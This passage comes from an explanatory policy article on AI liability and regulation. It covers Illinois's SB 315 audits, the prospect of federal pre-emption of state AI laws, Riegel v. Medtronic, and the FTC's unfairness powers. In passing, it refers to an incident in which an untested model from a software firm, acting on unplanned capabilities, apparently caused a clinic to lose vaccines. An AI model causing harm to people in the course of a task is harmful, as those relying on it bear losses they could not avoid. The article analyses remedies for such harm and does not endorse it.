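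Illinois has so far taken a different approach. It enacted SB 315 in July, and the provisions KPMG lists include no such shield. From 2028, the law requires large developers to have independent auditors check every year that they follow their safety plans. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties and remedies intact, so a company that complies with it can still lose a lawsuit.

#### Federal pre-emption

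Congress could override (pre-empt) all of these state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws and prepare a national policy. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. KPMG says it is unclear whether the administration will challenge the three safety laws.

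Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government worried that overregulation will discourage development. Some who want stricter rules also prefer a national law. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he wants a federal institute to regulate the kind of training behind the July incident. OpenAI hopes similar state laws will gradually become a national standard. Opponents answer that Congress is deadlocked, so removing state laws now would leave nothing in their place. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, points out that less than a year before the hack, some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws.

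For victims, the most important detail is whether pre-emption would reach tort law, which is also mostly state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred state claims over a heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved it in advance. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for such devices. Patients lost their right to sue, but an expert had at least examined the device. Pre-emption without comparable review would take away the clinic's claim and provide no protection in its place.

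#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need a new law to act, because it can already pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. This power suits cases involving unplanned capabilities because the agency can show that a practice is unfair without proving that anyone intended harm. A practice can be unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

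The FTC can also compel documents that METR and Redwood had to ask for. But it is weak at compensating victims, because the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering money for them in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). An FTC order might stop the software firm from selling an untested model to another building, but it probably wouldn't make the firm pay for the vaccines.
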